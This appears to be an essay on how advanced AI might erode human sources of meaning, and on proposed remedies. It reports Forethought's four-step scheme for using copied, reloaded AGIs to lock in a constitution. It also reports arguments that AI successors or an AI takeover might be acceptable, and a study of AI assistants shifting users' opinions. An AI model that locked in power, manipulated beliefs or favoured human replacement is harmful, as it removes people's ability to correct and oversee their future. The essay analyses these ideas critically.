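Suppose the old festival is worth 100, the new one would be worth 110, and the extra weight for whatever already exists is 20. The old festival then counts for 120 against 110, so the town should keep it. But if the council replaces it anyway, the new festival gets the extra weight and counts for 130 against 100. Bader objects that, on this view, people should regret the replacement in advance and be glad of it afterwards. If Cohen is right, later approval doesn't show that the people who objected were wrong, even if nobody has manipulated anyone.

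Nebel raises a related problem about restoring what people have lost. He imagines that All Souls College, an Oxford institution Cohen loved, turns into a Christian rock label and could then turn back. A conservative would surely want the old college back, but Cohen's principle gives a reason to keep whatever valuable thing exists now, which is the label. Similarly, people who wanted to revive their traditions after a century of aimlessness would need a reason other than Cohen's principle.

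Other philosophers base the case for preservation on people's attachments. According to Nebel, Samuel Scheffler thinks we have reason to preserve valuable things that we value. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, adds that breaking an attachment is painful. These views avoid the odd result that people must preserve every sandcastle, but they give us reason to preserve a tradition only while somebody cares about it, so that reason would disappear if AI led people to stop caring.

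### Keeping the future open

Ord sets a different goal, which he calls existential security: a state in which existential risk is low and stays low. *What is existential security*, a post that collects his remarks on the subject, includes his example of why a low risk isn't enough. If the risk stayed at 1% per century, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average. If the risk fell by a tenth each century, the chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe would be

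(1 − 0.01) × (1 − 0.009) × (1 − 0.0081) × … ≈ 90.5%

A society that kept its sources of meaning when superintelligence arrived could still lose them two centuries later, so it would need institutions that continued to detect and counter new threats.

In *Better Futures* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that people who worry about the long term pay too much attention to survival. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century, and that its future, if it survives, would be 10% as good as it could be. Guaranteeing survival would add 2% of the best possible value (20% × 10%), whereas making the surviving futures as good as possible would add 72% (80% × 90%). The numbers are illustrative, though MacAskill says they are close to his own views.

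This is a good reason to care about more than extinction, but it doesn't help much in defining a catastrophe. On MacAskill's scale, a happy world full of love, art and worthwhile work could still fall far short of the best, and it would be strange to say its inhabitants had suffered a disaster.

He told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he has "no clue" what a good society looks like. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) therefore proposes aiming for a good halfway point, as people lost in the wilderness might climb to higher ground before choosing a direction. A viatopia would keep many futures possible, encourage people to reflect on their values, help better arguments win, and be hard to overturn. These aims can conflict, since a society that protects its structure too well closes off some of its options.

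A viatopia mainly has to avoid value lock-in. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that AGI could make extreme forms of it technically possible. They define a global lock-in as happening when powerful actors could have ended up with many different values before some moment, but afterwards hold only a much smaller range and are very unlikely to adopt any others. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) points out that lock-in can happen even if those in power are free to change their minds, as long as they almost certainly won't.

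*MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review on the blog Overcoming Bias, criticizes MacAskill for mixing up two processes. One is that an immortal power might take over and forbid all change, and the other is that competition might eventually settle on whichever values spread best. The distinction matters for prevention because preventing one could make the other more likely. Spreading power widely makes a takeover harder, but it leaves more competitors whom nobody can restrain.

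### Five criteria

These ideas suggest five ways to tell an acceptable change from a catastrophe:

- Endorsement: people approve of the change after thinking about it with good information.
- Reversibility: they could undo it, and would if they found good reason to.
- Influence: what people do still affects how things turn out.
- Plurality: several ways of life survive.
- Continuity: people can still understand one another and their past.

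The criteria give sensible results in some familiar cases. The Crow's confinement to a reservation fails nearly all of them, because the Crow did not choose it, could not reverse it, and were left with little influence and unable to follow their way of life. The decline of religion in Scandinavia passes, since people mostly left religion by choice and can go back to church.

But none of them works as an absolute rule. Some good changes should be hard to reverse. Germany's post-war constitution forbids parliament to abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity by amendment, because its drafters had seen the Nazis destroy a democracy partly by legal means. A break with the past can also be worth the loss. Turkey replaced its Arabic script with the Latin alphabet in 1928, and reformers then purged so many old words that publishers have had to translate Kemal Atatürk's great speech of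 1927 into modern Turkish. Geoffrey Lewis, a historian of the language, called the reform "a catastrophic success". Yet literacy rose sharply, and Turks still have much that gives their lives meaning.

Preserving plurality also takes more than having many cultures. Ramsahoye (2026) argues in *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia* that each culture must be strong enough to pass on its way of life, and that borders must be open enough for people and ideas to cross. One culture may absorb the rest if borders are too open, while closed borders let each community lock in its own values, including cruel ones, and prevent anyone from leaving.

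### Four futures

The criteria conflict more when people apply them to possible futures. In one, contented people live in virtual worlds that they entered freely and may leave. In another, a benevolent AI guardian keeps human traditions alive by teaching the old languages and holding back anything that would crowd them out. In a third, a society bans advanced AI. In a fourth, people merge with machines, and in a fifth, they have fewer and fewer children and leave the world to the machines.

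| Criterion | Virtual worlds | AI guardian | Ban on advanced AI | Machine successors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsement | Probably, but the worlds shape what people want | Probably, but the guardian brought them up | By most adults, perhaps not by all their children | By those who choose it, perhaps not by the rest |
| Reversibility | Yes, while people can still cope outside | Only if the guardian allows it | Yes, if the law can change | Partly for merging, not for dying out |
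| Influence | Only inside the worlds | In small matters | Yes | Yes, if the successors count as people |
| Plurality | Millions of worlds, but few shared ways of life | Yes, though perhaps frozen | Yes, except those that need AI | Unknown |
| Continuity | Weaker each generation | Strong | Strong | Possibly excellent, possibly none |

The virtual worlds do best on endorsement but badly on continuity, though a follower of Harry Frankfurt wouldn't mind the weak continuity as long as people cared about their lives there. Under the guardian, traditions survive, but people have little say in whether they do. For example, a congregation could sing the same hymns as its great-grandparents, knowing that it would be singing them whatever it decided.

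A ban does best overall on these criteria, which is a reason to be suspicious of them. A society without advanced AI might go without a cure for dementia, and the criteria don't count that loss because they only measure whether people keep what gives their lives meaning. They also don't cover how the ban would work. One country could ban AI by ordinary law, but a lasting worldwide ban might require a power that could stop anyone, anywhere, from building it.

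Even a small community that rejects technology may limit its children's choices. In 1972 the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade. Justice William Douglas objected that nobody had asked most of the children, who might want to become pianists or astronauts. The Amish let young people decide as adults whether to join the church, and most join. But their choice is less free than it may seem from how many join, because they left school at 14 and would have to leave their family's way of life behind if they refused.

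### The case for machine successors

The roboticist Hans Moravec called intelligent machines our "mind children" in 1988 and expected them to take over from humanity as children take over from their parents. People who accept such a future have a serious argument, though they are easy to caricature as misanthropes.

We value people for their love, curiosity, humour and courage, and for what they understand and create, not for being made of carbon. If machines had all of these to a greater degree and could keep them for millions of years, preferring humans would look like prejudice. Our biological descendants won't share all our values either. A 13th-century nun would be appalled by modern London, but few Londoners think the world should have stayed as she knew it. In *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), the philosopher Derek Shiller concludes that if we could create artificial beings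 with much better lives than ours, we should arrange our own extinction to make room for them.

MacAskill's work gives this view some support. Forethought notes that an AI takeover would probably leave a civilisation behind, so anyone who thinks a takeover would be bad in the long run must believe that the AIs' civilisation would be worse than ours, as Forethought suspects most readers do. MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse also allow that a society run by AI systems could be nearly as good as possible if those systems found the right values and acted on them.

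The argument depends mostly on whether machines can be conscious, which nobody knows. A galaxy of clever machines that felt nothing might contain no love or curiosity. Since human extinction can't be undone, this uncertainty is a strong reason to wait, but not to refuse for ever, because later researchers might settle the question.

Another reply, based on Cohen's bias, is that humanity matters as the particular thing it is, even if something better could replace it. This helps if the successors would be only slightly better, but a large enough improvement could outweigh the bias, and defenders of succession usually imagine an enormous one. Nebel's own version of conservatism protects beings for whom things can go well or badly. It gives people now alive a strong claim against being replaced, but seems to provide much less reason to object to a future in which everyone lives out their life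 and nobody chooses to have children.

Gradual merging with machines is the hardest case to call a catastrophe. Suppose a woman replaces her failing memory with an implant at 80, then other parts of her brain over the next century, while keeping her friends, her jokes and her interest in birds. No one has died or lost what they lived for. Her neighbours could still have a complaint if they didn't want implants but could no longer follow any conversation without them. Her case also doesn't justify a company building humanity's successors without asking humanity.

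### When AI shapes what people approve of

Endorsement seems the fairest criterion because it leaves the decision to those affected, but it is also the easiest to fake. Forethought predicts that people living under a dictator after AGI would probably support the regime, because someone would have designed them to. People might also do this to themselves. A believer could alter their own brain so that no evidence would ever shake their faith, and would then sincerely approve of having done it.

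AI tools much weaker than a superintelligence can already shift opinions a little. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked about 1,500 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them an AI writing assistant set up to favour one side. These people were more likely to argue for that side, and their answers to a later survey also shifted towards it. The experiment was brief and many people have no firm view on the topic, but the assistant only suggested phrases, and a superintelligence that had been someone's friend for 20 years could influence them much more.

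Careful reflection doesn't fully solve the problem, since people would probably reflect with an AI's help. A better check is Bernard Williams's principle that people's acceptance of a power doesn't justify it if that power produced the acceptance. By this principle, the approval of people the guardian raised would count for little. But human parents also teach their children to approve of how they were raised. The difference is that most children meet other adults who disagree with their parents.

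Endorsement counts for more when people can hear from someone the AI didn't shape, have tried another way of life, and knew what they were agreeing to before the change. Even unanimous endorsement counts for very little if nobody can remember living differently.

### When protection becomes a trap

The obvious response is to protect valuable traditions before AI can change what people want. But a protector strong enough to do this reliably could also stop people from improving them. Forethought explains how a dominant power could use AI to enforce a constitution indefinitely:

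1. It trains an AGI whose goal is to enforce the constitution.
2. It gives that AGI control over police and military robots, or builds all such robots to obey the constitution.
3. It stores copies of the AGI in several places, so that no accident can destroy them all.
4. It regularly reloads the original to check that later versions haven't drifted from their goal.

Forethought compares the last step to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what the US Constitution means. The comparison is useful because both men lived with slavery and neither gave women the vote. If Mary Ward's league had been given such a guardian, British women might still be unable to vote, and the guardian could truthfully have said it was protecting a way of life many women valued.

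People could build one with decent motives. Those who have defeated a tyranny naturally want to make sure it never returns, and Forethought observes that they might think it reckless not to lock in their values. A government that was secure for only 10 years might also use that time to secure itself for another 20, and then for 40. Forethought calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The point of no return could therefore come long before anyone had the technology to rule for ever.

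Milder protection is less dangerous because a later government can end it. For example, a government can pay for schools to teach a language, or keep Sunday free of work. Such measures may fail, especially when people no longer care about the tradition. But keeping a tradition open to change seems to require accepting some risk of losing it.

### How would anyone know in time?

In 1980 David Collingridge described a problem with most new technology. Early on, people can easily change its course but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, it is part of so many lives that changing it is difficult. A loss of meaning would be a particularly bad case, since it could make people less interested in looking for signs of the loss.

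Psychologists already measure meaning with questionnaires. The best known is the Meaning in Life Questionnaire, which Michael Steger and colleagues published in 2006. People rate ten statements from 1 to 7. Five concern whether they feel that their life has meaning, such as "I understand my life's meaning", and five concern whether they are looking for it. If scores on both sets fell across a population, people would be losing both their sense of meaning and their interest in finding it.

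Small influences can affect people's answers to a questionnaire about meaning in life. Laura King and colleagues found in 2006 that people in a good mood rate their lives as more meaningful. Samantha Heintzelman and colleagues (2013) showed people photographs of trees, and those who saw them in the order of the seasons reported more meaning in life than those who saw them in a random order. Such effects matter less in a large survey, where moods average out, unless AI puts nearly everyone in a good mood. The questionnaire also doesn't measure whether someone's purpose is worthwhile, so a person devoted to a trivial goal, such as raising their daily step count, could get the highest score.

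A more detailed questionnaire might give earlier warning. The one by Login George and Crystal Park (2017) measures separately whether people can make sense of their lives, whether they have goals, and whether they feel that their existence matters. If machines made people redundant, the sense of mattering would probably fall first. But an AI that constantly told people how much they mattered could keep that score high.

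Records of what people do are harder to inflate. Governments and researchers can count how many people vote, volunteer, worship, marry or sing in choirs, but the choice of what to count matters. In 1995, the political scientist Robert Putnam reported that the number of Americans who went bowling had risen by 10% since 1980, while the number who bowled in leagues had fallen by 40%. A count of all bowlers would have missed the decline that concerned him. His critics pointed out that other groups, such as youth soccer leagues, were growing.

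Counts of participation can also miss a loss of judgement. KunYuan warns that a "human in the loop", who oversees an automated process, can become a "human at the end", who clicks to confirm what AI has already decided. The records would look the same in both cases. An inspector could check by giving some officials the raw evidence and others the AI's summary, and comparing their decisions. If the two groups kept deciding differently, the summary would be partly determining the decisions.

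Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring human influence more directly, for example by tracking the share of the economy that goes to AI instead of human workers, how much money AI systems spend without supervision, and how much of the culture people encounter comes from machines. They also suggest tracking how complicated laws become, as a rough sign of whether people can still understand them. These figures would be fairly easy to collect, but they measure how much AI does, and people could delegate a great deal and still be in charge.

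A measure called empowerment comes closer to what people mean by influence. Alexander Klyubin and colleagues defined it in 2005 for robots and other agents, and researchers have since used it to design AI assistants that keep people's options open. It is the largest amount of information that someone's actions could carry about what happens next:

empowerment = max I(A; S)

Here A is the person's action, S is the later state of the world, I is the information A and S share, and the maximum is over all the ways the person could choose actions. If each action has only one possible result, empowerment in bits is log₂ of the number of different results. A town council that can bring about eight different budgets has log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If AI officials adjust the spending afterwards so that every vote leads to the same budget, the council has log₂ 1 = 0 bits, though it still meets and votes.

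Choosing what to include in S is difficult. Someone might be able to move mountains in a virtual world, and so have enormous empowerment, but have none over anything they share with others. The measure also gives the colour of the town hall door as much weight as the closure of the school. And it is hard to estimate in real life, because nobody can rerun a council meeting to see what a different vote would have done.

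Reversibility is easier to test, because people can try doing without AI for a while. Airlines have pilots practise flying by hand so that they can still do it when the autopilot fails. Similarly, a council could run its affairs without AI for one month a year, or a school could have pupils settle their quarrels without asking a chatbot. If people found that they no longer could, or were furious at being asked to, they would learn that their reliance on AI might be getting hard to reverse, early enough to act on it.

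All these measures need a baseline from people who grew up without AI, and researchers won't be able to collect one for much longer because so many teenagers now use AI.

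## What has been proposed and tried?

Detecting a loss of meaning early would help only if people could then do something about it. Kulveit and colleagues, who proposed several of the indicators, write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment. Many partial remedies exist, but most were first developed for related problems, such as poverty or dying languages, and much of the evidence for them comes from those problems.

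### Teaching AI what people care about

Edelman and colleagues proposed thick models of value because preferences don't show why people want something. They also object to written rules, because a rule such as "be helpful" leaves too much open. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, an AI could follow that rule by supplying them, by refusing so that he learns, or by explaining only the ideas.

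A thick model of value adds structure, which Edelman and colleagues compare to a grammar that limits what counts as a sentence without determining what people say. Such a model might exclude things people want only as a means to something else, or require some reason to think that a new value improves on the old one. An assistant using such a model would find out whether a user who wanted "healthy living" cared about the joy of moving or about her blood test results.

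The most developed version is moral graph elicitation. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tried it on 500 Americans who were representative of the country by age, sex and politics. OpenAI funded the trial, according to Edelman and Klingefjord (2023), in *OpenAI x DFT*. Participants chose one of three awkward questions that a chatbot might face. In one, a Christian girl who is considering an abortion asks what she should do. The process then runs as follows:

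1. **Interview.** The participant tells an interviewer, which runs on GPT-4, what the chatbot should consider. If he answers with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", it asks about choices he has made himself, or about someone he admires, and what that person would pay attention to.
2. **Values card.** The interviewer lists what he attends to and leaves out merely practical points. (Someone choosing a restaurant for a talk with an old friend needs it to be open, but only the wish for a place that suits an intimate talk counts as a value.) A participant who began with the Bible might end with a card about helping the girl find mentors with more experience of life.
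3. **Comparison.** GPT-4 writes stories in which someone moves from one card's value to another's. Participants read three of them and judge whether the person became wiser. "Wiser" means that the new value clarifies what mattered in the old one, or balances it against something else that matters.
4. **Graph.** Each value becomes a point. If most participants agree that B is wiser than A in a particular context, an arrow runs from A to B.
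5. **Ranking.** PageRank, the method Google first used to rank web pages, picks the winners. An arrow counts for more if it comes from a value that itself ranks highly.

Ranking values with PageRank can give a different result from counting votes. Participants in the trial thought it wiser to help a woman facing a choice work out her own view than to give her a list of different viewpoints. Suppose they had also thought it wiser still to introduce her to women who had faced the same choice. A simple count would tie the last two values, since each was preferred once. PageRank, at its usual setting, scores the three values in the ratio 1 : 1.85 : 2.57, so the introduction ranks first. Klingefjord and colleagues compare this to filling a job by asking everyone for the best person they know and following up the referrals, instead of holding a vote.

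In the trial, 97% of participants ended up with a values card, and the finished graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. "Informed Autonomy", the most common value among women who had considered or had an abortion, rose in the ranking as more comparisons came in, although nobody had told the system to treat those women as experts. Three quarters of participants said they had gained respect for the others.

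Edelman and colleagues later wrote that 89% of participants agreed that the process and its output were fair, even if their own value didn't win, but the original question was narrower. Klingefjord and colleagues showed each person their own value beside two neighbouring ones, and 89% agreed that their value had ended up in a fair position. That is still impressive, but people can approve of where their own value was placed without having judged the whole graph. They also couldn't have judged the behaviour of a chatbot trained on the graph, because the study didn't train one. GPT-4 also conducted the interviews and wrote the stories, so some of the agreement may be due to its skill at making a change of mind sound wise.

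This becomes a bigger problem with superintelligence. Klingefjord and colleagues hope that a superintelligence could propose new values and arrows for the moral graph, which people would then check, but those people would be judging stories by a writer far more persuasive than GPT-4. A good moral graph might stop institutions from chasing the wrong goal, but it wouldn't stop AI from making people redundant. For example, an AI could know exactly why a father loves reading to his daughter and still read to her better than he does.

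### Rules that developers write

AI companies already publish rules about how much their models should let people rely on them. Anthropic released the current version of its rules, *Claude's Constitution*, in January 2026 and uses it in training. It accepts the kind of reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection". For example, a programmer may want working code without a lesson in how to write it. Under these rules, Claude should comfort someone who comes to it for comfort, but also show that it cares about the other support in that person's life.

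Because Claude talks to so many people at once, Anthropic also asks it to consider its effect on society, encourage independent thinking and avoid contributing to "a homogenization of views". A section on preserving important structures in society gives two examples: checks on power, and people's ability to reason for themselves. Anthropic wants Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that people need to seize power illegitimately, and to refuse to help, even if Anthropic asks. This would partly restore a check that Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to remove. But both examples concern how a society argues and governs itself, so Claude must rely on its general judgement about whether to protect things like choirs, crafts and congregations.

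In its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI promises not to let anyone use its models for "undermining human autonomy, or eroding participation in civic processes". OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company wants a gradual transition to AGI so that people and institutions have time to adapt. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) also stresses customizability, which respects users' choices but could work against these aims by adding to fragmentation if everyone's assistant came to share its owner's outlook.

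Training a model to follow good intentions is much harder than publishing them, and Anthropic warns that Claude might not always live up to its new constitution. Sharma and colleagues found Claude agreeing too readily with users' suspicions, but they studied conversations from the month before the constitution came out, so their study can't show whether it helped.

A critique in Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, also objects to the document's content. It calls the document "aggressively" WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) because the values it lists centre on the autonomous individual. Anthropic concedes that its approach isn't fully neutral. The criticism matters here because many traditions give people's lives meaning through obedience. If a novice in a monastery asked Claude about a rule she found hard, an assistant that kept encouraging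 her to reach her own conclusions might not serve her well, though it would if the monastery were abusive.

Even good rules apply only to the company that wrote them. Users who want flattery can switch to another company's model, and many can run a free model with no such rules on their own computer.

### Paying companies for better lives

Companies will also keep producing whatever they get paid for, so Edelman and colleagues propose AI "market intermediaries". Thousands of customers would let an AI agent bargain for them. The agent would learn what they valued, sign contracts with suppliers, and pay the suppliers based on its assessment of how the customers fared. In an example from Meaning Alignment Institute's *Introducing Full-Stack Alignment*, a fitness provider would earn money from its members' lasting vitality instead of their membership fees. Edelman and colleagues also suggest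 higher taxes on business that has little to do with human wellbeing, such as zero-sum financial speculation, or that harms it, such as selling addictive products.

The Meaning Alignment Institute outlined these intermediaries in June 2025 and planned an experiment. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models of value in general as "still mostly theoretical". Payment by results has a longer but mixed record. From 2010, investors funded support for men leaving Peterborough prison in England, and the government agreed to repay them if reoffending fell. It fell by 9% compared with similar prisoners elsewhere, so the investors got their money back with a return. But reoffending is fairly easy to count. When the British government paid firms to find work for unemployed people under its Work Programme, evaluators found that some firms concentrated on the people easiest to place and did little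 for the rest.

A company paid for "flourishing" could likewise inflate its results by recruiting customers who are already cheerful, or by coaching customers on the questionnaire. The scheme also needs customers with money to spend, which many people wouldn't have if they lost their wages and received no other income in their place.

### Keeping people in charge

Kulveit and colleagues propose two kinds of remedy besides their indicators. One is to limit AI directly. Governments could require humans to make critical decisions, restrict what AI systems may own, and tax AI revenue to pay for human participation in important fields. Kulveit and colleagues call these limits stopgaps. Companies will try harder to get around a limit the more money it costs them, and a country that adopts limits on its own may lose ground to countries that don't.

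Human oversight can also fail without anyone breaking the rules. Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that people mostly can't do this job. They tend to defer to the algorithm or overrule it in the wrong cases. The policy may then do harm by making a bad system look safe.

The other remedy is to strengthen people's influence, for example with faster and more representative democratic procedures, or with AI delegates that argue for their owners' interests at machine speed. Ireland's experience with abortion shows that ordinary people can handle a divisive question when they have time. In 2016 and 2017, 99 randomly chosen citizens spent five weekends on the issue and recommended a much more liberal law. In a 2018 referendum, 66% of voters agreed to remove the constitutional ban. These citizens met each other, unlike the participants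 in the moral graph trial, but the process took months, and AI companies would not wait that long.

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that more democracy would be enough, because a state that follows its voters more closely is also more vulnerable if the culture around those voters goes wrong. They think the deeper difficulty is that nobody has a convincing picture of a society in which very capable AI does most things and people still matter. They are therefore proposing remedies without yet being able to describe the society those remedies should bring about.

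### Cash and guaranteed jobs

Basic income is the most popular answer to mass unemployment. In each of the following trials of it, researchers chose the recipients at random.

| Trial | Payment | Work | Wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland, 2017–18: 2,000 unemployed people | €560 a month for two years | About six more days of work in the second year | Life satisfaction of 7.3 out of 10, against 6.8 for others |
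| Texas and Illinois, 2020–23: 1,000 people on low incomes | $1,000 a month for three years | About 1.3 fewer hours a week | Less stress and better mental health in the first year, but not afterwards |
| Germany, 2021–24: about 120 people living alone | €1,200 a month for three years | No clear change | Higher life satisfaction and a stronger sense of purpose |

The trials don't support the fear that people with free money stop doing anything, and they give only modest support to the hope that people will turn to art, study or good works. In the American trial, which OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman helped to fund, recipients spent more of their freed time on leisure than on anything else, and as a whole they didn't invest significantly more in education. The German recipients did spend more time with other people. The evidence for improved wellbeing also has weaknesses. Fewer than a third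 of the Finnish recipients answered the survey, and an even smaller share of the comparison group did. The German trial was small, and its participants had volunteered for the chance of free money, so those who missed out may have been disappointed.

All of these people also lived among neighbours with jobs, and they knew the payments would end. The trials therefore provide a good deal of evidence about relieving money worries, but almost none about a society where nobody's work is needed. Ziesche and Yampolskiy proposed "unconditional basic meaning" to supply the meaning that an income doesn't provide.

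A guaranteed job can provide purpose as well as income. The best recent trial was in Gramatneusiedl, the Austrian municipality that includes Marienthal. From October 2020, the regional employment service offered a paid job there to everyone who had been out of work for more than a year. Some went to ordinary employers, and others renovated furniture or looked after public gardens. The economists Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner randomly split about 60 participants into an early group and a late one, and also compared the town with similar towns. Participants gained income, security, a more structured day, more company, higher social standing and a stronger sense of shared purpose. Their physical health didn't change. Long-term unemployment in the town nearly disappeared.

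Jahoda and her colleagues had found most of these things missing in the same place ninety years earlier. The result also fits the experiment with Rohingya refugees, in which paid work did more for people than the same money without work. But the trial was small, and the gardens needed looking after, so it doesn't show whether work that nobody needs would help as much.

The political theorist Jon Elster argued in 1988 that a right to work could defeat its own purpose. People respect themselves for doing something that others value, so a job that exists only to give them self-respect is unlikely to provide it. The gardeners of Gramatneusiedl could reply that people enjoy the gardens. If a machine could tend the gardens better for almost nothing, the gardeners would have less reason to think that others value their work, though they would still have one another's company and a reason to get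 up. A job guarantee is therefore a promising remedy while AI has displaced only some workers, but doubtful once AI can replace them all.

### Heritage and religion

Governments have been trying to save endangered customs for decades. In 2003, UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural agency, adopted a convention on "intangible cultural heritage", which includes songs, crafts and festivals. The more than 180 countries that have joined must draw up inventories of living traditions and help communities pass them on. UNESCO's international lists now include more than 800 traditions, including Sicilian puppet theatre and the French baguette.

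UNESCO's 2003 convention on intangible cultural heritage defines that heritage as what communities recognise as their own and keep recreating. A song that people no longer sing therefore isn't living heritage, even if a perfect recording survives or robots perform it. This makes the convention a better model for protecting meaning than an archive.

UNESCO's heritage lists can help keep traditions alive. In 2011 UNESCO put Xoan singing, from the Vietnamese province of Phú Thọ, on its list of traditions in urgent danger, when most of the people who knew it well were old. The province paid for teaching, younger people learned the songs, and in 2017 UNESCO moved Xoan to its ordinary list. Vietnam might have made the effort anyway, and critics point out that listing often turns a custom into a show for tourists. Nobody can make young people want to learn the songs, and listing would do little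 if AI gave them something they liked better every evening.

A second UNESCO convention, from 2005, is better suited to the danger of homogenisation. It confirms that states may protect the diversity of cultural expression with subsidies and quotas. Since 1996, France has required private radio stations to play a minimum share of songs in French, usually 40%. Many stations met the target by repeating the same few hits, so in 2016 parliament passed a law limiting how far repeats of the top ten could count towards it. A quota for human-made work would probably invite similar tricks, and regulators would first have to identify which work was made by humans.

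AI can also serve a tradition when the people the tradition belongs to control the AI. In 2018 Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, asked Māori speakers to read phrases aloud and collected more than 300 hours of recordings in ten days. It needed people to do this because no machine could yet speak in their place. Te Hiku Media used the recordings to build speech recognition for the language and kept the data from large technology companies.

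The Vatican has addressed meaning more directly than any government. *Antiqua et nova*, a note issued by two of its departments in January 2025, repeats an earlier teaching that work is part of the meaning of life on earth and that technology should not increasingly replace it. It also warns that people who have drifted away from God may look to AI for meaning or fulfilment, and says that putting a human artefact in God's place is idolatry. In his message for World Communications Day in 2026, Pope Leo XIV warns that overly affectionate chatbots can shape people's feelings without their noticing, and urges people not to give up thinking for themselves.

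The Catholic Church has about 1.4 billion members and can act on such advice through its parishes, schools and charities. These institutions matter more than the documents, because a parish gives people something to do together and someone to do it for. But Catholics ignore plenty of papal teaching, and people who don't believe in God have no reason to accept the diagnosis of idolatry, though they may well agree with the Church about chatbots.

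### Slowing down or staying out

Almost every remedy so far assumes that superintelligence will arrive and that people must live with it. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, instead calls for a ban on developing it until scientists broadly agree that this can be done safely and controllably and there is "strong public buy-in". More than 100,000 people signed, including Prince Harry, Steve Bannon and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The introduction mentions concerns about economic obsolescence, disempowerment and loss of dignity as well as extinction.

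The condition requiring public consent matters most for loss of meaning. Losing a vocation can't count as a defect in a safety test, but voters could withhold consent for that or any other reason. An effective ban would address every kind of failure except those that weaker AI is already causing.

Restraint has sometimes worked. Scientists have been able to clone mammals since 1996, and as far as anyone knows, nobody has cloned a person. But cloning people offers little profit and no military advantage, while superintelligence could bring both. No government has adopted the proposed ban on superintelligence.

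A community can also restrict technology for itself. The Amish accept some machines and reject others. Each church district, of perhaps 20 to 40 families, sets its own rules by considering how a device would affect their life together. In the early 20th century, leaders in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, banned telephones in the home because they decided that these encouraged gossip and replaced visits. Families later got permission to share a telephone in a small hut at the end of a lane, where they could call a doctor but wouldn't stay for long conversations. Few other groups judge technology by its effect on visiting, and the growing Amish population suggests that the method works for them.

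It works partly because everyone nearby follows the same rules. Victoria Goodyear and colleagues (2025) compared 30 English secondary schools, some of which restricted phones during the day. Pupils at the stricter schools had no better mental wellbeing and spent about as much time on their phones and social media overall. The study was observational, but the result would make sense if pupils make up for the lost time at home.

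Economic pressure is a greater danger to the Amish than temptation. Land has become so expensive that in many settlements most men no longer farm and instead run workshops that sell furniture and sheds to outsiders. If machines made equally good furniture for a tenth of the price, the Amish would depend on customers who cared who had made it. A country that renounced AI would face the same problem on a larger scale, and would also have to worry about defending itself.

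### Should governments concern themselves with meaning?

Official plans for AI in late 2026 are mostly about control and security. Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, promising outside testing and shared alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web. The UN's secretary-general, António Guterres, wants a global framework for managing AI risks. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants countries to agree that humans must keep control of AI, and has proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks, independent checks and beneficial use. "Beneficial use" could include helping people live meaningful lives, but none of the compact's headings mentions meaning. Human control would make some losses easier to prevent, but it wouldn't prevent redundancy, since people in Bostrom's solved world have kept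 control and still have nothing to do.

Many people will be glad that governments leave the subject alone. States that took charge of meaning have a terrible record. After the Nazis crushed Germany's trade unions in 1933, they set up Strength through Joy, an organisation that gave workers concerts, hikes and cruises, and took over the clubs that workers had run for themselves. A democratic government would behave better, but it would still have to decide what makes a life meaningful, a question that philosophers disagree about and believers have fought wars over. Kulveit and colleagues also worry that a state that protected people from harmful AI culture would gain great power over what its citizens read and hear, at a time when it needed those citizens less than ever.

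This objection is strong against official purposes but weaker against measures that protect the time, places and company people need to find their own. Germany's Constitutional Court made roughly this distinction in 2009, when it struck down a Berlin law that let shops open on all four Sundays before Christmas. Two churches had brought the case, but nobody has to attend church on Sundays, and the court held that a common day of rest also protects family life, clubs and recovery from work, whatever people believe.

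Governments can hardly avoid influencing how people find meaning. They decide what schools teach, where a town may build a hall and whether people can lose benefits for volunteering, and a government that did nothing would leave most of the influence to technology companies. In England, doctors can refer lonely patients to a "link worker", who helps them find an activity they choose, such as a choir, an allotment or a walking group. This respects patients' freedom but may not help much. Bridget Kiely and colleagues (2022) reviewed eight studies of such schemes and found little or no effect on quality of life, though most of the studies were weak.

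It is harder to protect shared sources of meaning without restricting people's choices when those choices weaken something others depend on. If half a congregation left for AI preachers tailored to each of them, the rest might be too few to keep the building open. A government could help pay for its upkeep. Banning the preachers would probably save more congregations, but the government would then be deciding which sermons people may hear.
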